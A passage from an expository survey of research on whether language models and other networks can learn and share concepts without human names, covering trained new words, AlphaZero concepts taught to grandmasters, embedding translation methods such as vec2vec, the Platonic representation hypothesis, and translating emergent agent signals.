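| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The trained words worked well for everything except long answers. The other two columns come from asking the model what its new words meant.

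### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "self-verbalization" for a model's own description of a word it has been trained on. Gemma's training included only questions and answers, with no descriptions of these words. Yet when the researchers asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as "like a digital shrug" and lacking complete or meaningful content.

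The model could make up such a description, so Hewitt and colleagues test it with a plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and measure whether the model's answers change in the same way. To produce the paragraph-length descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, along with nearly identical questions without the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condensed both sets of answers into one instruction. These instructions scored 83% on average, almost as high as the trained words.

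The average may be misleading, partly because Gemini may have learned about a word from Gemma's behavior while answering rather than from Gemma's description of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", because Gemma's replies about the word were themselves full of "like". The same could have happened with the words for short answers or flattery. For example, if a prompt asks a model about its flattering answers and also triggers flattery, the reply will probably be flattering. The resulting descriptions would still be useful, but they would reflect the stronger model's ability to infer a word's meaning from Gemma's behavior.

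The other problem is that different concepts can have the same measured effect. For the wrong-answer word, the training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description instructed the model to reply with one random word, a random string of characters or an unhelpful remark, and to avoid complete sentences. It scored 127%, more than the word itself, because the judge rated only how wrong the answers were, and random strings count as very wrong. A person who read the description would learn the wrong concept. A plug-in score shows only that the text has the effect being measured. The reconstruction score for an activation has a similar limit, since false sentences can also score well on it. A stricter test would compare the answers themselves, for example by having people guess whether the word or its description produced them.

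### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers, then prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. One was "lack", which seemed unrelated. When they added "Give me a lack answer" after questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For a tiramisu recipe, Gemma's output listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The result led them to propose that models have machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to people but have similar effects on models.

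The word also worked in another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut the median response from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, reports that explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may describe the trained word better than the researchers' own label did.

Gemma's full reply helps explain the result. The reply defined the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "zero" and "void". The etymology was invented, but the association with absence reflects something about very short answers, and people can follow that connection once someone points it out. The effect was much weaker than that of the trained word, which reduced the average to about 2 sentences.

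Some of the other synonyms may come from the embeddings where training started. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Both lists seem to describe the starting words more than what the vectors learned to do. Asking for an "accurate" answer already cut the average length from 787 words to 597, so "accurate" was not a neutral starting point for a word about length.

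It would help to know how many unrelated adjectives have similar effects in the same sentence. Asking for a "record" answer left the number of sentences almost unchanged, so not every odd request has such an effect. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so the transfer of "lack" between them is only weak evidence that the word has a meaning for machines in general.

### Most of the concepts already had names

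Hewitt and colleagues created the training answers for their seven concepts by prompting a model in plain English, with instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." Each concept could therefore be described in about a sentence before anyone trained a word for it. The experiments show that a single vector can represent a concept people already have, and that a model can often describe that concept in words. They don't show that either would work for a concept people lack.

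The same is true of five more complex concepts from a benchmark called AxBench, such as references to islands or to payments and salaries. The trained words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency, relevance and use of the concept. Prompts that described the concepts in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92, so these concepts did not require new words.

The closest thing to a machine concept in the paper is a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property but can't reliably recognize it in a text. Hewitt and colleagues trained the word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When they asked for a more probable answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Requests for answers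 that were both probable and full of numbers rarely led to short ones, so the model hadn't just learned to write short answers. This word would be a good subject for self-verbalization, because if Gemma could explain what makes an answer probable under Gemini, and the explanation passed a plug-in evaluation, people would learn something they didn't already know.

### Whether a word keeps its meaning

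A real word works in sentences its speakers have never heard. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether their new words do too, using five of their concepts. Words trained in only one sentence pattern scored 101% in that pattern, 75% when the request was rephrased, and 52% when the prompt asked for two concepts at once, such as flattery in a single sentence. Training with sixteen patterns raised the last two scores to 96% and 76%, though these words were also trained for about ten times as many steps. So a word trained in one context has a meaning that partly depends on that context, and more varied examples help reduce that dependence.

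They also tried negation, as in "Give me a not ~short answer", and reported scores of 76–91%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the score for a negated request is 100% minus the usual score. A word that the model completely ignored would therefore get about 100%.

Training sometimes made the new embeddings unusually long, which worried the researchers because the model had never handled such vectors. Adding a penalty for lengths above 1 improved most scores but lowered the score for using two concepts at once from 76% to 54%. The trained vectors work for the kinds of use covered in the training examples, but how they behave elsewhere is an open question, as it is for other unnamed points.

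A trained embedding can't be moved directly to another model, because each model has its own coordinates. In Gemini, Hewitt and colleagues tried the English word "lack" rather than a trained embedding. Examples are easier to transfer. When they put ten training examples of a made-up word into the prompt, Gemma averaged only 46% on five concepts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. A strong enough model can learn this kind of word from a short list of examples, without any training.

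### Words for pictures and skills

New words appeared earlier in image generation. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) mentions textual inversion, which trains a new word for a frozen image generator from pictures of a particular object or artistic style. ELODIN, a method from 2023, can create such words from text alone, so that the same invented concept can appear in several images. These concepts often have no name, as with one particular toy cat, but a person can look at the generated pictures and see whether they are right. A word that changes how a language model writes is harder to check, because the change may not be visible in any one answer.

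Berthon and colleagues trained words for procedures, each made of 20 new tokens. They started with a very small model that could already perform seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each. They then trained one word for moving the last digit to the front and another for replacing odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. During training, the model practised each new operation alone and in combination with most of the old ones. They tested whether it could combine the new operation with an old one left out of that practice.

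Accuracy on pairs with the omitted operation averaged 85% for the odd–even word and 72% for the word that moved the last digit. For the second word, accuracy was only 52% and 46% when the omitted operation was one of the two kinds of sorting. Making a word longer than 20 tokens kept accuracy nearly perfect on familiar combinations but reduced it on new ones. A longer word has more room to fit the training examples without capturing the general rule.

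Two words trained separately could also work together. In a test with a larger model, Berthon and colleagues trained one word for *modus ponens* (inferring B from A and "if A then B") and another for statistical syllogism (applying a usually true generalisation to a particular case). With both words in the prompt, the model usually wrote a short text containing both forms of argument, although it had not been trained on the two together. These skills also have names and definitions, so the experiment tests how well separately trained words combine, not whether they can express concepts beyond language.

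In one of their preliminary experiments, a word did help models more than a description. Four open models had to apply the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Every prompt included three worked examples, and adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy substantially more than adding a correct statement of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor the rule helped. "XNOR" is about 15 times rarer in books, so the models presumably had less chance to connect it with the procedure. A word can therefore trigger something in a model that an accurate description doesn't. But the description of XOR is complete and a person could follow it, so the result reflects a limitation of the models rather than of English.

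### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

The most serious attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used no words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and compared it with weaker lines that it had considered. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and that the chosen line expresses it more strongly. So they looked for a v with

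v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a weaker line. Many vectors usually satisfy these conditions. To choose between them, they kept the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates as small as possible, which tends to set most of the coordinates to zero.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the chosen line went through (3, 1) and (4, 2) while the weaker line went through (1, 1) and (2, 2). At each step, the lines differ only in the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0) meets the conditions. So do (1, 5) and (1, −20). The preference for small sums picks (1, 0), the simplest of these directions, but we can't tell from the two lines of play whether the program itself uses it.

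A concept then had to be teachable to another network. Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same inequalities held, which they call prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student did better on the held-out prototypes after training on prototypes of the same concept than after training on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

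The remaining concepts had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from each set of directions:

novelty = (error with directions from human games) − (error with directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates would pass both filters.

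The novelty score ingeniously avoids asking whether a concept sounds familiar, but it measures what occurs in games rather than what players know. A grandmaster could understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it. The score also depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, and that representation may leave out distinctions that matter to players.

### Four grandmasters

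All four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

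| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the variation between concepts alone implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, so it probably isn't luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say they would need a larger one to draw statistical conclusions.

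Unlike the network, the players had no control condition. Nobody studied random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time, so the results don't show whether the players learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway, which is plausible, but player 1 found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first round and five in the last.

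The experiment with the student network gives another reason for caution. Training the student on one concept's prototypes also improved its play in random positions more than training on random positions did. The student evidently learned something more general than the concept from the prototypes, and the grandmasters may have too.

### Which concept did the players learn?

Adding examples reduces the number of possible rules, but any finite set of examples still fits many. In the digit tasks that Berthon and colleagues used, 472 becomes 247 either by sorting the digits in ascending order or by moving the last digit to the front. A second example, 831 becoming 183, rules out sorting. It doesn't rule out moving the first two digits to the end, which gives the same result as moving the last digit to the front for every three-digit number, but not for 1234.

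The grandmasters had four examples of each concept, and the positions were far more complicated than three digits. In two puzzles for one concept, AlphaZero's best moves were a bishop move that provokes a weakness near the enemy king and a queen move that prepares an unusual pawn advance. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that exactly what the examples have in common may not be clear. The player who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

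Both puzzles also fit a much simpler rule, which is to look for a quiet move that a strong player would normally dismiss. Someone who learned only this rule would solve more puzzles in the final round without learning AlphaZero's concept. A concept applied in every puzzle, so the puzzles would not have corrected a player whose rule was too broad. An easy test would be to include final puzzles for a concept the player had not studied. If the player improved just as much on those, they had learned something general rather than the specific concept.

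People learn most of their concepts from a few examples. A child who is shown three dogs usually learns to apply the word "dog" to the same animals that adults do. People tend to generalise in the same way because they find similar things similar. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero judges similarity differently. It puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces, for example, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, positions that are close together in AlphaZero's space may seem unrelated to a grandmaster, who will look for a connection that makes sense in human terms. Learning from examples would then be least reliable for the concepts most unlike our own.

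The players did learn something from AlphaZero. They found moves they would have missed before, and one called an idea useful but "not natural". However, a player can benefit from a similar concept almost as much as from the original.

Researchers can tell the two apart in AlphaZero because the direction v can be computed for any position and line of play. After studying the prototypes, each player could write down the rule they had learned. Researchers could then look for positions where that rule and v favour different plans, and see which plan the player chooses. Since v also came from a finite number of comparisons, it may itself be only a neighbour of the concept that AlphaZero uses. Researchers could test this by weakening v inside AlphaZero and checking whether the program stops choosing its original plan.

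## When two models refer to the same point

A researcher can't copy the numbers for a useful direction in AlphaZero into another chess program and expect them to mean the same thing, because separately trained networks arrange their spaces differently. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small autoencoder on handwritten digits several times, encoding each image as two numbers so they could plot it. The distances between digits were much the same each time, but each run rotated or mirrored the whole arrangement differently. As with the rotated axes of a VAE, nothing in the training favoured one orientation.

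They then connected the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. The average error on the digits rose from 0.66 to 97.8 (in the paper's units). VAEs had similarly large errors, but their decoders still produced sensible images of the wrong thing.

### Shared landmarks

Moschella and colleagues' solution is to describe a point by its similarities to a fixed set of examples that both models can process, which they call anchors. If e(x) is a model's vector for an input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

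r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), ..., cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

Suppose one model has a point at (0.6, 0.8) and two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosines are just the dot products, 0.6 and 0.8. A second model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, which moves every (x, y) to (−y, x). The point is now at (−0.8, 0.6), and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The similarities are

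(−0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.6

(−0.8 × −1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.8

The coordinates have changed, but the description is the same. A reflection or a uniform stretch wouldn't change it either. Shifting the whole space away from the origin would change it, so the method requires both spaces to have roughly the same centre.

Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of English word vectors, with about 20,000 words in common and 300 random words as anchors. The two original vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, while its two relative representations averaged 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The surroundings matched less well, with the overlap between the lists of ten nearest neighbours equivalent to about five shared words. That is enough to recognise a word, but a receiver trying to identify an unnamed point has to rely mostly on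 its neighbours.

Relative representations also let researchers combine parts of different networks, provided the decoder has been trained on them. With these representations, the error for digits with a mismatched encoder and decoder fell from 97.8 to 2.8. In another test, a classifier trained to judge English product reviews was given Spanish ones from a separately trained Spanish model. It scored 83 out of 100, compared with 90 for English reviews and 44 for Spanish ones without anchors. The anchors were reviews and their translations. When matching sentences from Wikipedia were used instead, the score was 79, so anchors don't have to resemble the things they are used to locate.

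Switching to a different encoder lowered scores more for narrow categories than for broad ones. One image classifier scored 92 on 20 broad categories with its own encoder and 77–84 with three others. On 1,000 narrower categories, it scored 79 with its own encoder and 31–48 with the others.

### What the anchors leave out

Two anchors aren't enough to identify a point in three dimensions. With anchors at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the points (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and (0.48, 0.64, −0.6) both have similarities of 0.48 and 0.64, so their descriptions are identical even though the points lie on opposite sides of the plane that contains the anchors.

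In larger spaces too, the similarities determine only the part of a vector that lies in the anchors' span. If the vector's length is known, they also determine the length of the remaining part, but not its direction. With 300 independent anchors in a space of 768 dimensions, the remainder could point anywhere in the other 468. If all the anchors are named things, the receiver can't fully recover whatever lies outside their span.

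Named anchors can still convey unnamed points. If the anchors span the whole space, a point's similarities to them determine its direction, even if nobody has a word for that point. In practice, though, two models never agree exactly on the similarities, and the resulting error is far larger in some directions than in others. Suppose we add a third anchor at (0.995, 0, 0.1), only slightly outside the plane. The two points now have similarities to it of 0.54 and 0.42, so the description distinguishes them. But the receiver has to divide by 0.1 to recover the third coordinate, so a disagreement of 0.03 between the models becomes an error of 0.3.

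The same constraint applies to methods that fit a map between two spaces from paired examples. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) fits a linear map between separately trained spaces from only 10 pairs. Ten pairs alone determine such a map in at most 10 independent directions, so how it acts in the other directions depends on further assumptions about how the spaces correspond.

### Translation without shared examples

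Sometimes two spaces can be matched without any known pairs. In the toy colour space, "blue" is at (8, 2), "green" at (2, 8) and the dark blue at (4, 1). Blue and green are 8.5 apart, green and dark blue 7.3, and the two blues 4.1. Someone who found three unlabelled points with these distances in another space could work out which was which. With only "blue" and "green" this would be impossible, because swapping them leaves the distance between them unchanged.

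Researchers first used this idea to translate words between languages, as *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended it to embeddings of whole passages with a method called vec2vec. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts. It learns to translate through a shared intermediate space, under four conditions:

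1. A second network, which learns to spot translated vectors, should be unable to distinguish them from real ones. The same applies in the intermediate space.
2. A vector that goes into the intermediate space and back to its own space should return unchanged.
3. So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
4. Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

A translator could meet the first three conditions and still turn texts about gardening into texts about tax law and back, the same kind of swap as the false descriptions in an NLA. The fourth condition makes this much harder, because gardening and tax law have different relations to everything else. When Jha and colleagues removed the fourth condition for one pair of models, the share of correct translations fell from 91% to 0%. Removing the third condition had the same effect.

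A translation counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 embeddings in the target space was the one for the same text. For 20 combinations of five models, 82–100% of translations were correct. Three of the models descend from the same earlier network, BERT, and between those three, untranslated vectors did about as well as translated ones. Between unrelated models, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, so the main evidence that translation works comes from those pairs.

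However, the method is fragile. Only 3 of 15 training runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy, so a user without any pairs would need a way to recognise the good runs. On patient records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia passages and search queries used in training, accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%.

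Cosine similarity barely fell in some of these failures. For one pair of models, it was 0.83 on familiar texts and 0.82 on patient records, while the share of correct translations fell from 84% to 1%. All of a model's embeddings have a large part in common, so even a wrong text gets a high similarity.

Jha and colleagues also applied the inversion method ZSinvert to translated embeddings of company emails. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed at least some information about the original email in 80% of cases. An email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec", which preserves the topic but little else.

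*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got better results with a much simpler procedure. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, measures the similarities between cluster centres, and pairs the centres so that the two sets of similarities agree as closely as possible. Using these pairs as reference points, it roughly matches individual texts, fits a rotation to the matches, uses the rotation to find better matches, and repeats. This gave 96–100% accuracy for all 20 combinations in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar tested only the familiar kind of text, so the results don't show whether the simpler method would cope better with patient records.

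### Can the maps carry unnamed points?

Jha et al. and Dar tested their maps only on embeddings of real texts, which leaves open how well the maps work for a point that no text produced.

Dar's result is encouraging for points between texts, because a linear map W preserves averages:

W(½a + ½b) = ½Wa + ½Wb

If a linear map translates two texts well, it also puts their midpoint close to the midpoint of the correct translations. The network in vec2vec is not linear, so it may not do this.

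But with the average vector subtracted, Dar's translations had a mean cosine of only 0.49–0.71 with the correct embeddings, depending on the models, which corresponds to angles of about 45 to 61 degrees. A typical translation is therefore at least about as far from the correct embedding as the midpoint between two unrelated texts is from either text. The correct text is still the nearest one, because unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles. A receiver with a list of candidate texts can therefore correct the error by choosing the nearest. An unnamed point isn't on any such list, so the receiver has to use the inaccurate vector as it is.

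A direct test would be to average the embeddings of two texts in one model, translate the result, and check whether its nearest texts are the same in both models. Points further from the texts would be harder to translate. The fit barely constrains the map in directions where the texts hardly vary, so the map may be close to arbitrary in those directions, like the third coordinate in the example with a poor anchor.

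### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes, on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which could explain why separately trained models might have similar spaces. It gives three reasons for this convergence: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best ones, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

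They support this with a derivation for an idealised world made up of events, which one model observes as images and another as words. Each model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With ideal training, the dot product of two vectors becomes

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 1.39, whether the model sees photographs or reads sentences. Both models therefore learn the same dot products, and two sets of vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

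The derivation requires every event to have exactly one image and one description, with no information lost in either. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a sentence can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes the case where information is lost as still open.

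Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They say they don't know whether to regard this as strong agreement with some noise or as poor agreement.

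### The Aristotelian reply

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that bigger models can get higher similarity scores without agreeing more. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, a real score s becomes

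s′ = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 therefore shrinks to 0.14.

This correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare whole spaces. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one such measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since spaces that match completely also have matching neighbourhoods.

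Later papers dispute both halves of this conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over many layers. With fixed layers, the trend for whole spaces kept its direction, so Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each space into a tree using the shortest possible links. The trees matched more closely as models improved, which suggests agreement beyond local neighbourhoods. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

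Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the local agreement. They consider ten neighbours among 1,024 items a coarse measure, because ten is about 1% of the collection. With 15 million items, the overlap in the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a dense collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption describes the same model of car. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to ten neighbours covering shorter distances in a larger collection. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored 0.35–0.62, so two language models are much more likely to agree on details than a language model and a vision model.

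### Far from any shared example

These hypotheses have different consequences for an unnamed point. Suppose two models arrange shades of grey along a line. One has black at 0, grey at 4 and white at 10, and the other has them at 0, 1 and 10. In both models, grey is the nearest neighbour of black and of white, and black is the nearest neighbour of grey. But the point halfway between black and white, at 5, is close to grey in the first model and far from it in the second. The instruction "go halfway from black to white" would therefore produce different shades in the two models.

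If the Platonic hypothesis were exactly true, a rotation worked out from enough varied examples would place every midpoint correctly. If only neighbourhoods agree, naming shared examples can still locate a point very close to them, but this becomes less reliable as the distance grows. Neither hypothesis covers points that no input produces, such as the colour with a negative amount of blue light. Two models could represent all real inputs identically and still respond differently to such a point.

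Even if two models converge, people may not understand what the models share. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could independently arrive at a distinction that has no adequate human description. Vectors could then convey it from one model to the other. Their agreement also wouldn't prove that the distinction reflects something in the world, because models trained on much the same internet text can pick up the same quirks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences may make systems more alike too.

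### What it takes to share a referent

By the strictest standard, two models refer to the same thing only when their coordinates match. This works for two copies of one network, but it is the wrong standard for separately trained networks. The mismatched autoencoders produced the wrong images even though they received exactly the right coordinates.

Matching points by their relations to other points is more useful than matching their coordinates, because rotating a space doesn't change those relations. A point in one model corresponds to a point in another if both have the same similarities to shared anchors, or at least the same neighbours. Researchers can measure this without knowing what the point means. A match doesn't show that both models use the point in the same way. Two thermostats can measure temperature on the same scale, but one may turn on the heating below 18 degrees and the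 other below 21.

A point's use matches in two models when both draw the same conclusions from it and changing it has corresponding effects on their behavior. For the point between "purple" and "trumpet", which GPT-J defined as a flower, both models might infer that the thing it represents grows in soil. Koepke and colleagues cite studies of networks that behave alike despite differences in their internal representations, so use can match even where relations don't.

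The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a problem for all such standards in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" fit exactly the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and changing that translation can compensate for changing the translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers say and do.

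Matching coordinates doesn't solve this problem. Two copies of a network are in the same state when they process a picture of a rabbit, but that doesn't settle whether the state stands for the rabbit or its parts. Matching relations doesn't solve it either, because if rabbits are similar to hares, rabbit parts are similar to hare parts, and the same substitution works throughout the space. Anchors don't rule out the substitution, because every anchor that shows a rabbit also shows its parts.

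Matching use rules out more interpretations, because a concept's causal role limits what it can mean. Suppose the state feeds into a mechanism that counts, and a single rabbit gives a count of one. This favours "rabbit" over "rabbit part", since a rabbit has many parts. Quine's linguist could still defend "rabbit part" by reinterpreting the number. In a network, however, researchers can test the same mechanism on coins and chairs, change its inputs one at a time, and follow the effects through later layers. Anyone who insists on "rabbit part" then also has to reinterpret the counts of coins and chairs, and everything that depends on them.

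Quine could answer that a sufficiently thorough reinterpretation will always fit the evidence. He may be right, but the remaining interpretations would all predict the same result for every experiment, so choosing between them wouldn't affect whether one model can use what another conveys. The same uncertainty applies to ordinary words like "rabbit", which people still use to communicate.

The difficulty with unnamed points is more practical. Researchers can check what a model does with "rabbit" in thousands of sentences, but a point halfway between love and Gödel's theorem has few established uses to check against. Many interpretations of it therefore remain possible, including some that predict different behaviour. Researchers could narrow them down by translating the point into a second model and running the same content tests on both models.

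## Models that send vectors instead of words

Two networks that train together can develop their own code, so nobody has to match up their spaces afterwards. The simplest model of how such a code gets its meaning is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender knows the state of the world, a receiver doesn't, and both do best if the receiver's action fits the state. Suppose the weather is either rainy or sunny, the sender can raise a red or a green flag, and the receiver can take an umbrella or leave it at home. If red means rain and green means sunshine, they succeed every time. The reverse works equally well, so the colours have no meaning apart from how the two players use them.

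In another stable outcome, the sender always raises the red flag, so it carries no information, and the receiver ignores it. They succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If there are three equally likely states that each need a different action, but only two flags, the players can succeed at most two-thirds of the time.

### Translating Neuralese

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of networks that played similar games using vectors of 64 numbers as signals. In two of the games, both players saw a pair of colours or bird photographs, and the sender had to convey which was the target. In the third, each player drove a car and had to reach its destination without colliding with the other, which it couldn't see. Training rewarded success, and nobody specified what the vectors should mean.

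The researchers had no parallel texts to translate from, so they compared what a listener could infer from each message. If a listener sees x_b and receives the message z, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each situation x_a that the sender might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The translation of a vector is the human message that leads to the most similar beliefs. Similarity is measured by KL divergence, averaged over situations in which the messages are likely to occur. For the driving game, the researchers used about 400 games between paid participants to learn how people use messages.

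Suppose the target is equally often blue, green or the blue-green at (5, 5), and the agents have a separate vector for each. People always call the first two "blue" and "green", and use each word half the time for the blue-green. A listener who hears "blue" should give blue a probability of 2/3 and blue-green 1/3. A listener who receives the agents' vector for blue-green should give blue-green a probability of 1, so the vector's distance from "blue" is ln(1 ÷ 1/3), or 1.10, and its distance from "green" is the same.

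An exact match has a distance of 0, so neither word is a good translation. But the method always returns the nearest message, however far away it is. A large distance could serve as a warning, but someone who reads only the translation sees an ordinary word. In the colour game, the candidates were single words that appeared at least five times in the human data, so the method couldn't return "halfway between blue and green". Andreas and colleagues leave composing new phrases to future work.

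When no message matches exactly, the translation that gives the listener the most accurate belief may not lead to the correct action. In one of their examples, one language has a word for "hexagon", but the other has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever to indicate whether a shape is large. The hexagon is large, but the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief about the shape, but translating it as "few" leads the listener to pull the correct lever despite holding a false belief.

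Andreas and colleagues choose accurate beliefs because they want people to understand the agents. They prove that if the distance is at most D and rewards run from 0 to 1, this choice lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2D). For a close match with D = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. For the blue-green example it is 1.48, which is more than the entire reward, so the bound gives no guarantee when no human message fits.

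In the colour and bird games, this method did better than choosing messages at random or choosing the message people were most likely to use in the same situations. In the driving game, which was harder, a simulated human listener had to tell which of two situations a message came from. The listener was right 77% of the time with human messages and 57% with translated vectors, where guessing would give 50%. When an agent played alongside a recording of a human player, translation by belief led to success in 67% of games and random translation in 64%, so completing the game is weak evidence that a translation is right.

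The colour game also offers some evidence that vectors can make finer distinctions than common words. Agents that used vectors were nearly perfect, and a model that used human words did somewhat worse. But the simulated listener scored slightly higher with vectors translated into words than with human messages. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better strategy, which still worked after translation. So at least part of their advantage came from choosing better among existing words.

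### Passing on a model's working state

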